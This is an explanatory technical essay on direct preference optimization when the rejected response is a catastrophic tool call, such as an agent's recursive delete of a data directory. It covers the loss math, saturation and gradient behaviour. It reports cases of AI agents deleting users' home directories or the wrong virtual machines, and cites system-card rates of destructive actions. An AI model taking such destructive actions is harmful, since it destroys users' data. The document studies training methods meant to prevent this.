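# Direct preference optimization when the rejected response is a tool call the model would almost never make

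## Preference pairs, tool calls and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a context and two responses to it, the *chosen response* and the *rejected response*. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO dates from 2023 and was first used for dialogue and summarization. Developers now also apply it to agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a command line, a mail client or a database.

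An agent can do harm that a chat model cannot do on its own. A *catastrophic tool call* is one whose execution would do severe or irreversible harm, such as deleting a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. A developer who wants an agent never to make such a call can use it as the rejected response in a preference pair. But a competent model usually gives that call almost no probability already, and DPO works by changing probabilities, so it is unclear what such a pair can change.

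### A tool call as a string of tokens

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a sampling routine picks one. An agent's tool call is also a sequence of tokens, written in an agreed format that names the tool and gives its input. A program around the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then continues writing. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tool-use tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. The agent normally alternates between calling tools and reading the results until it writes "Final Answer".

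So a tool call has a probability, just as a sentence does. Let $x$ be the context: the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and everything that has happened so far. Let $y$ be a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over responses to a context; $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

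$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the *log-probability* of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds 0 to the total, one with probability 0.5 adds −0.69, and one with probability 0.001 adds −6.9.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. (ToolEmu contains a similar request, and Plaut notes that the agent should infer that important files must stay.) In the chosen response, the agent lists the large files and asks before deleting anything. In the rejected response, it calls a recursive delete, which removes the data directory and everything inside it. This call has an illustrative length of 40 tokens and an illustrative log-probability of −60, which is a probability of about $10^{-26}$.

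Five of the 40 tokens account for nearly all of that total. They spell out the delete command, its flags and the path of the data directory, and they contribute −55 nats, an average of −11 each, or about 1 chance in 60,000 per token. The other 35 contribute only −5 nats. They are the routine parts of a tool call, such as the opening marker, the tool's name, quotation marks and brackets. Their average probability is about 0.87 because the model would write much the same tokens around any harmless command.

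### The loss and its gradient

Before DPO, developers usually trained models on preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collected human comparisons between responses, fitted a separate reward model to predict them, and then trained the policy by trial and error to produce high-reward responses without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss function can replace the last two stages.

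Their derivation starts from RLHF's own objective, which is to maximize the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty for drift. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, between the policy and the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In DPO the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The policy that solves this problem, written $\pi^*$, has the log-probabilities

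$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Then comes the useful cancellation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption about human comparisons, a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both responses share the context $x$, so the $Z(x)$ terms drop out, and what remains involves nothing but the policy and the reference model. With $y_w$ as the chosen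 response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Each logarithm in $m$ is a *log-ratio*, a response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's log-probability. The difference $m$ between the two log-ratios is the *margin*, which the loss multiplies by *beta*. Beta times a log-ratio is DPO's implicit reward. A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model, because it takes a larger margin to reduce the loss by the same amount. Plaut gives 0.1 as the usual default and also tries 0.05. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with beta at 0.1 on more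 than 100,000 pairs.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. This holds for every pair, however improbable its responses. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response in the disk-space pair by 2 nats and lowers that of the delete command by 15, from −60 to −75. The log-ratios are now +2 and −15, so the margin is 17. With beta at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.17.

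The gradient of the loss, which determines each update to the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training steps in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets the strength of both pushes. It is one half when the margin is zero, approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response far above the chosen one, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. At the margin of 17 above, it is about 0.15. A pair is saturated when its margin is so large that the pair produces almost no further gradient. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without the weighting factor and found that it could make the model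 degenerate.

DPO adjusts the same parameters to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, but its loss depends only on the margin between them. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls by more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

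For each preference pair, the DPO loss needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. A language model can compute the log-probability of any string, even one it would never generate, so any string can serve as the rejected response. The responses are fixed in advance, so DPO needs no sampling during training. This takes much less computation than reinforcement learning, which has to generate and score new responses throughout.

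### Where rejected responses come from

A response is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* if it came from elsewhere, such as another model, a person or an edit. The original DPO recipe starts on-policy because Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model and then have people label them. When a dataset's responses came from a model that is unavailable, they recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch but directly addresses only the chosen side.

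*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current on-policy recipe. Its developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Every rejected response in such a dataset comes from the model being trained, so the training penalises responses it actually produces.

This method does not work for a catastrophic tool call. At a probability of $10^{-26}$, the delete command would turn up about once in $10^{26}$ samples. That figure is for one exact string. Other strings would destroy the same directory, so the behaviour as a whole is more probable, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Sampling settings also make the command less likely to appear. The LLM-jp-4 recipe samples with a "top-p" of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the distribution, so a token with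 1 chance in 60,000 will nearly always be excluded.

Tests of recent models suggest that this shortage occurs in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of destructive action in workplace tasks that evaluators deliberately made easy to get wrong, using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A developer could collect rejected responses by sampling Sol, but Astra's samples on those tasks would supply none, although an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate far above $10^{-26}$.

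So developers who want such pairs make them. *SafeMobile* (2025) describes a safety model for phone agents whose training data include risky trajectories (full records of an agent's run). The researchers create these by inserting a high-risk action from a list covering 12 categories of risk. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) concerns "virtual" tools that structure a model's reasoning. Its researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro corrupt good tool traces, for instance by leaving out an essential call or choosing the wrong tool, which gave 3,000 seed examples. A separate perturbation model then produced rejected traces on a larger scale, for a total of 18,654 pairs.

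The chosen response can also come from outside the model. The developers of Index SLM compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) led it to refuse. They adopted the model's own refusals.

An off-policy response can still be probable under the policy. Plaut ran 27 language models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks, had evaluator models score the resulting 3,888 trajectories, and paired those whose scores differed by at least 2 points on a 3-point scale. One of the four models he then trained, Mistral NeMo 12B, had contributed no trajectories, so all its training pairs were off-policy. But all the open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, so many of the rejected trajectories were probably close to what NeMo would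 have done. The rejected response in the disk-space pair, by contrast, is *far off-policy*, meaning that it is off-policy and also has a probability close to zero under the policy.

Another way to collect rare mistakes is to create situations that provoke them. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits in the middle of a task. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained the next model by reinforcement learning with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) likewise relies on sampled trajectories, comparing those from the same prompt. Both approaches take more work than writing down a bad command, because they require running the agent.

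### Improbable, dissimilar and severe

The delete command in the disk-space example is improbable under the policy, is worded quite differently from the chosen response, and has severe consequences. Responses often have some of these properties without the others, though the properties are easy to confuse.

The probability of a tool call depends on the model and the context. A recursive delete with a log-probability of −60 nats after a vague request for disk space may be the most likely continuation after "remove the old build folder". According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands, including recursive deletes. An improbable response can also be harmless, since a reply of random letters is far less probable than the delete command and harms nobody.

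Similarity depends on both responses in a pair, so it can change while the harm done by the rejected response stays the same. Suppose the rejected response deletes the data directory and the chosen response deletes a cache folder inside it. The two commands share almost every token, but the rejected one is as destructive as it would be in any other pair. Razin and colleagues attribute likelihood displacement to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses, so shared wording is only a rough guide.

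Severity depends on what happens when the call runs, and real accidents often come from commands that resemble routine ones. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Most commonly, the model had full access to the machine, tried to set up a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that points to it, and deleted the real one by mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects similar reports from users. In one, Anthropic's Claude added a slash to a delete command while cleaning up packages in an old project and wiped the home directory of a Mac. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case with an ordinary command. A user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model could not find them and ran its destructive cleanup on three others. OpenAI adds that the absolute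 rates of such behaviour were low, though they were still far above $10^{-26}$.

The DPO loss has no term for severity. Its only inputs for each pair are which response was chosen and the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. A pair about a misplaced comma and a pair about a wiped disk produce the same loss if their margins are equal, so any extra caution about wiping disks has to come from outside the loss.

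How does the DPO loss change the probability of a delete command that already sits at −60 nats, and how many updates pass before the pair saturates? Which outputs gain the probability the command loses? In some settings most of it goes to the output that was already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. When does the response that lists the files and asks first lose probability too? The practical question is whether training on this pair makes an agent more careful with the commands it is liable to run, such as a cleanup with one wrong character in the path. There is reason to doubt it, because in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones and saw little change in performance. Their experiments did not concern catastrophic tool calls, so we also need to know what tests on tool-using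 agents show, and whether a different loss or starting model would do better.

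## What the objective asks for when the rejected action is already near zero

DPO takes its goal from the RLHF objective, which weighs expected reward against drift from the reference model. A short calculation shows that this goal requires very little when the rejected tool call is already very improbable, though training may fall short of it.

### How much a rare disaster weighs

Written with probabilities instead of logarithms, the optimum from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO is

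$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The exponential multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results.

Suppose a catastrophic tool call has a reference probability $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ and a reward of $-10^6$. It contributes $\varepsilon$ times its reward, or −0.01, to the expected reward. A sloppy answer with a reward of −1 that the model gives 1% of the time contributes the same amount. The delete command in the disk-space example has a probability of $10^{-26}$, so its reward would have to be $-10^{24}$ to lower the expected reward as much as that sloppy answer does.

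The exact optimum removes the call. With beta at 0.1, the exponential multiplies the call's probability by $e^{-10{,}000{,}000}$, and the probabilities of the other responses rise by about one part in $10^8$ to compensate. This change gains 0.01 and adds a drift penalty of only about $10^{-9}$. But a real optimizer only approximates the optimum, and a change that improved ordinary responses by 0.02 on average without affecting the call would score higher than removing the call.

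### A label records agreement

The harm of $10^6$ entered that calculation because somebody wrote it into the reward. A preference pair has no place for it.

The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to labels only through how often judges agree. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of judgments favour the better response. A difference of 5 means 99.3%, a difference of 10 means 99.995%, and a difference of a million is indistinguishable from 100%. Telling 10 from a million would take more than 20,000 judgments of the same pair, because a difference of 10 produces only about one dissent in that many, and most pairs get a single judgment. Agreement also depends on how obvious a flaw is, not on how much damage it does, so judges will be as unanimous about a misspelled word as about a wiped disk.

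The labels also omit the absolute level of the reward, because they depend only on differences between rewards. A harmless response compared with a disastrous one therefore gets the same label as a brilliant response compared with a harmless one.

At an exact optimum, it would matter little that the labels don't record severity. When beta is 0.1, a reward of −1 already makes a response about 22,000 times rarer, so mild and extreme penalties both nearly eliminate it. Severity matters when the same parameters are used across many contexts and fixing some errors means leaving others. Training on these labels then gives a wiped disk no priority over a milder error.

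### The optimum as a ratio of frequencies

Pan and colleagues work out what DPO uses as a reward when the labels leave out severity, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the dataset's chosen response to $x$ is $y$, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the probability that its rejected response is $y$. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent given $x$.

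Their proof differentiates the loss with respect to the whole policy. A shorter route uses a lemma that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt from the theory of classification. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the loss is lowest when $\beta m$ equals the log-odds of the preference, the logarithm of how many times $a$ beats $b$ for each time $b$ beats $a$. In the dataset, $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ the rejected one with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse has probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Leaving out the context $x$, the condition is

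$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Both sides have the same form, a quantity for $a$ minus the same quantity for $b$. So a single policy meets the condition for every pair if $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which gives Pan and colleagues' theorem:

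$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The independence assumption makes it possible for one policy to match all the log-odds. In general, Wills and colleagues show that such a policy can exist only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. If they don't, no model, however large, can match them all.

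With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that appears twice as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 before rescaling. Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy maximizes an RLHF objective whose reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. That reward depends on how often a response appears among the chosen and rejected responses, not on how much harm it does. A developer could try to signal severity by repeating a harmful response, but the effect would be small. Raising the delete command from 1% of the rejected responses to 10% lowers its reward by only $\log 10$, about 2.3.

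### How often an ideal dataset would contain the command

The theorem also works in reverse. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from the policy a developer wants and ask which distribution the rejected responses should come from. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model. Setting $\pi_w$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the theorem above and solving for $\pi_l$ gives their formula, in which $\pi^*$ is now the target policy:

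$$\frac{\pi_l(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \propto \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Suppose the target makes one rare action 1,000 times rarer and leaves everything else almost unchanged. With beta at 0.1, the right-hand side is $1000^{0.1}$, or almost 2, so the rejected responses should contain that action about twice as often as the reference model would produce it. To make the action ten billion times rarer, they should contain it only ten times as often. For the delete command, these rates in the rejected responses are $2 \times 10^{-26}$ and $10^{-25}$, so an ideal dataset of any feasible size would not contain the command.

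A developer who writes the command into 1% of the rejected responses includes it about $10^{24}$ times more often than this recipe would. If the chosen responses contained the command at the reference rate, the theorem's exponent of 10 would make the command $10^{240}$ times rarer in the target policy than before, which is a far larger reduction than anyone needs.

Researchers disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly different, and Won and colleagues propose their formula to settle the question. At a beta of 0.1, the formula gives a distribution very close to the reference model's. They tested the theory on small synthetic policies whose targets were sharpened or flattened versions of the reference, and DPO came closer to the target than four rival losses. The formula is less useful in practice because sampling from its distribution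 requires the target policy, which the developer does not yet have. It also assumes that the data cover every possible response and that no response has a probability of exactly zero.

### A certain preference has no finite optimum

Hand-made pairs violate that last assumption. When a context has only one pair, the chosen side of the dataset puts all its probability on one response and the rejected side puts all its probability on another. The ratio in Pan and colleagues' theorem is then 0 for the rejected response, which gives a target probability of 0. The ratio is infinite for the chosen response, because its denominator is 0, and undefined (0/0) for every other response. Their proof divides by both densities, so it covers none of these cases.

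The loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, is above zero for every finite margin $m$ and keeps falling as the margin grows. If a pair always carries the same label, no finite margin is optimal. In Wills and colleagues' lemma, the optimal value is plus infinity.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference between them. The optimal policy then gives the worse response a probability of zero at any value of beta, because no finite drift penalty can offset an infinite reward difference.

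RLHF has the same problem on paper. In practice, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, its separate reward model underfits such preferences and returns finite rewards, and this keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that restraint. (Some later losses restore it by giving the margin a finite target.)

For ordinary pairs, the preference often looks certain only because there are too few labels. If 80% of judges would prefer one answer, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. In the disk-space pair, however, any sensible judge would reject the delete command, so additional labels would also be unanimous and an infinite margin accurately reflects the data.

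An infinite margin need not require a drastic change in the policy. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, trained on pairs that share no responses. They prove that a policy reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen response has a probability above zero. Beta can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change which policies minimise the loss.

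One policy that meets this condition for the disk-space pair is the reference model with $10^{-26}$ of its probability removed. Another puts nearly all its probability on a response outside the dataset and leaves the chosen response at one in a billion. Both achieve the lowest possible loss. Fisch and colleagues present the second kind as a danger of DPO. For a far off-policy pair, the first kind is just as important, because it shows that a developer can fully minimize the loss and still have an agent that behaves as it did before.

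### Improvement over the reference

The DPO loss pushes the policy to widen the gap between the two responses even when the reference model already ranks them correctly. If the chosen response in the disk-space pair has an illustrative log-probability of −20 and the delete command is at −60, the reference model makes the chosen response $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, times as probable. With the same beta, a loss based only on the policy's own probabilities would start at 0.02, leaving almost nothing to correct. DPO subtracts the reference model's lead of 40 nats, so its loss starts at 0.69, as it would if the two responses were equally likely.

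Wills and colleagues define an accuracy measure that counts a pair as correct when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. If the reference model favors the chosen response over the rejected one by 40 nats, a policy that favors it by 41 is counted as correct and one that favors it by 39 as wrong, though both would pick the chosen response essentially every time.

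The implicit reward also doesn't reflect how much a change in log-probability affects the model's behavior. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes it as poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small. The survey does not discuss tool calls, but the delete command illustrates the problem. If training lowers the command from −60 nats to −75, its implicit reward falls to −1.5, while its probability goes from $10^{-26}$ to about $10^{-33}$, a change that no practical amount of sampling could detect. A response that the model gives half the time would also have an implicit reward of −1.5 after falling 15 nats, but the model would almost stop giving it.

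Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study the case where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one a model's lead. From the formula for the RLHF optimum, they derive that the optimal policy's lead equals the reference model's lead plus the reward difference divided by beta. If the reference model's lead is negative enough, the sum is still negative and the optimal policy still prefers the rejected response.

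A cleanup command with one wrong character in its path could easily be very unlikely and still be more likely than the preferred response, asking first. Suppose the agent gives the faulty command a log-probability of −10 and asking first a log-probability of −35, a gap of 25. With a reward difference of 2 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy narrows that gap by 2/0.1 = 20, to 5. It would still issue the faulty command about 150 times as often as it asks. At that point the DPO loss for the pair would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, which would look like progress on the training curve.

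Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when this happens, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds, however the reference model ranks a pair. The second claim looks right for the optimum. A reward difference of 2 means that 88% of judgments favour asking first, and with labels in that proportion the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 20, which is also the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues' example still shows that neither method guarantees a policy that prefers the chosen response. The methods differ when every label favours asking first, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and long enough training would reverse the ranking.

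The objective therefore requires a change that a developer could observe in the agent's behaviour for the faulty cleanup command, but not for the recursive delete at −60 nats.

### What is left for generalization

Fisch and colleagues' result describes what the loss requires, but training can change the model more than that. In a model that stores one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, each DPO update on the disk-space pair raises the chosen response's score, lowers the delete command's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores alone. Lowering the command's score moves at most $10^{-26}$ of probability. Raising the chosen response's score can have a visible effect. If that response starts at a log-probability of −20 nats, an increase of 20 in its score would make it about half of all samples.

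But the size of that increase does not depend on the rejected response, because in this model the margin starts at zero and grows at the same rate for every pair. If a string of random letters replaced the delete command, the agent's observable behaviour would be the same. Any improvement comes from the chosen response, and a developer could get it by ordinary fine-tuning on that response alone.

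Pan and colleagues similarly prove that an update on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a response outside the dataset unchanged. Their proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can move independently. This is only an approximation even for the simple model above, because probabilities must sum to one, and it is much less accurate for a language model, which computes every response with the same parameters. Lowering the probability of a recursive delete's tokens in one context can change how the model treats other paths, other commands and other users' requests.

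Any benefit from choosing a catastrophe as the rejected response has to come through those shared parameters, and the objective alone does not determine how training will change them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too restricted to represent every possible reward. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the result depends on how often each pair of responses appears. One mix of pairs produces the desired policy, while others produce the opposite or no change. The share of catastrophic pairs in a dataset does not affect the optimum in Fisch and colleagues' simplified model, but it may determine what a real agent learns.

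## How the training signal runs out

As the margin $m$ grows, the gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks, and with it the pushes on both the chosen and the rejected response.

### The first update

At the first update every margin is 0, so the disk-space pair has a gradient weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$. The weight would be the same if the delete command's log-probability were −6 or −600 instead of −60.

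Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that how bad the rejected response is makes no difference either. They had GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 6 and built sets of pairs whose ratings differed by at least one point, at least two, and so on up to five. The average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92 across these sets, but every pair still started with a margin of zero. The trained models' win rates differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence about severity, because the number of pairs also fell, from 148,764 to 1,815.

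*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that describe images, concludes instead that DPO learns almost nothing from off-policy responses. In its argument, the reference probability of a chosen response goes to zero. The log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ then goes to infinity because its denominator vanishes, so the margin also goes to infinity and the gradient weight goes to zero.

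The mistake in the argument is to shrink the denominator while holding the numerator fixed. The two are equal at the first update, so even a response with a probability of $10^{-26}$ has a ratio of 1 and a log-ratio of 0. The same reasoning applied to a rejected response would send the margin to minus infinity and raise the weight to its maximum, $\beta$, so it would also wrongly predict an unusually strong gradient for the delete command.

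The weight can start near zero if the reference model is not a copy of the starting policy. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses, which raises the log-probability of one of them from −70 nats to −20, and then runs DPO with the older model as the reference. If the rejected response's log-probability is unchanged, the pair starts with a margin of 50 nats and contributes almost no gradient.

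### Why the rejected response moves first

The two responses share a gradient weight, but their own gradients can differ greatly in size. At each position a softmax turns the model's scores for the possible tokens, called logits, into probabilities. For a token $k$ with probability $p_k$, the squared length of the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is

$$\lVert \nabla_z \log p_k \rVert^2 = (1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2$$

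If the logits were free parameters, a small training step would change the token's log-probability in proportion to this number.

Where the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same tokens, their gradients cancel. After they diverge, each response has its own contexts and distributions. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.95 and its only alternative has 0.05, the squared gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2$, or 0.005. If a rejected token has a probability near zero and two other tokens have 0.95 and 0.05, the squared gradient is $1 + 0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 1.9. The rejected token therefore loses log-probability about 380 times as fast as the chosen token gains it.

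Further training makes this imbalance worse because the chosen token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1, while the rejected token's gradient stays near 1.9 however low its probability falls. Only the weight shared by both gradients slows that fall.

The gap is smaller for whole responses. Suppose the chosen response in the disk-space pair has a log-probability of −20 because it consists of about 390 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Its squared gradients add up to about 2. In the delete command, the five rare tokens contribute about 9.5 and the 35 routine ones about 1.2, for a total of 10.7. The command's log-probability then falls by more than 5 nats for every nat the chosen response gains. If the −20 nats came from a few surprising tokens instead, as they might in a reply written by a person, the chosen response's log-probability would also change quickly.

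Measurements on real models mostly show the same imbalance. For *3D-Properties*, an early analysis of why DPO can be unstable, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They trained each model four times, varying whether the chosen and rejected responses came from the larger Baichuan2 model or from outside sources. In seven of the eight runs, log-probabilities changed more for the rejected responses than for the chosen ones. When the rejected responses came from a smaller Qwen model, the 33-billion-parameter model's average log-probability per token fell from −1.12 to −1.43 for the rejected responses and barely changed for the chosen ones, from −0.346 to −0.344. In the eighth run, the chosen responses were textbook solutions to which the same model assigned low probability, and the rejected responses were its own mistakes.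 The log-probability of the chosen responses changed about twice as much as that of the rejected ones in that run.

Yan and colleagues explain the "drastic drop" in rejected responses differently. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities instead of the logits, and find that the derivative for the rejected response is larger than that for the chosen one by the factor

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

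For the disk-space pair, this factor is $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, but its size mostly reflects the choice of units. Training adjusts logits, and a change in a logit alters a tiny probability by only a tiny amount, which cancels the large factor. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, warn of unbounded updates because of this factor, but Yan and colleagues also find, in an appendix, that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale.

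Their toy model shows how far a rejected response's probability can fall when nothing stops it. A small neural network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and the rejected responses started at a probability of 0.12. Their probability collapsed over 2,000 passes through the data. The plot in the version published in 2025 has a scale that runs down to $10^{-38}$. The researchers imitated off-policy responses by starting them at 0.02, so the toy model does not test a response as improbable as the delete command.

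### How quickly a pair saturates

The table follows the disk-space pair with beta at 0.1, assuming that the probability of the chosen response stays fixed and only the probability of the delete command changes.

| Margin (nats) | Gradient weight, as a multiple of beta | Loss | Log-probability of the delete command | Probability of the delete command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −60 | $10^{-26}$ |
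| 20 | 0.119 | 0.127 | −80 | $10^{-35}$ |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −110 | $10^{-48}$ |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −160 | $10^{-69}$ |

Once the margin is large, the weight shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, shows that the length of the gradient is at most $2M\beta e^{-\beta m}$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the length of the gradient of either response's log-probability. The weight shrinks faster when beta is larger. At a beta of 1, the weight divided by beta falls to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 nats, compared with 50 nats at a beta of 0.1.

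If each update widens the margin in proportion to the gradient weight, the number of updates needed to reach a margin of $m$ is proportional to $e^{\beta m} + \beta m - 1$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching a margin of 50 takes about 18 times as many updates as reaching 20, and reaching 100 takes about 2,600 times as many as reaching 20. Most of the growth in a pair's margin therefore happens early, after which the margin nearly stops growing.

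When the log-probability of the delete command has fallen from −60 to −110, the loss is 99% lower than at the start, but the agent's sampled behaviour may not have changed.

A plot by Cho and colleagues illustrates Fisch and colleagues' result that the loss can reach its minimum without the chosen response becoming more likely. For a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is lowest along the edge where the rejected probability approaches zero. On a similar plot for the disk-space pair, with probability on a linear scale, the entire drop in the command's probability would fit into a strip about $10^{-26}$ wide.

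Because the chosen and rejected responses share the same weight, saturation also nearly stops the model from learning the chosen response. At a margin of 50 nats, the push towards listing the files and asking first is about 75 times weaker than at the start. At the rates estimated above, the chosen response would account for only about 8 of the 50 nats. With token-by-token probabilities, the choice of rejected response affects how much the chosen one gains, unlike in the simpler model with one score per response. A rejected response full of rare tokens quickly becomes less likely, which widens the margin and shrinks the weight. A plausible mistake made of likelier tokens would fall more slowly and leave more time to learn the good behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response does not use this weight, so a growing margin would not cut off learning in the same way.

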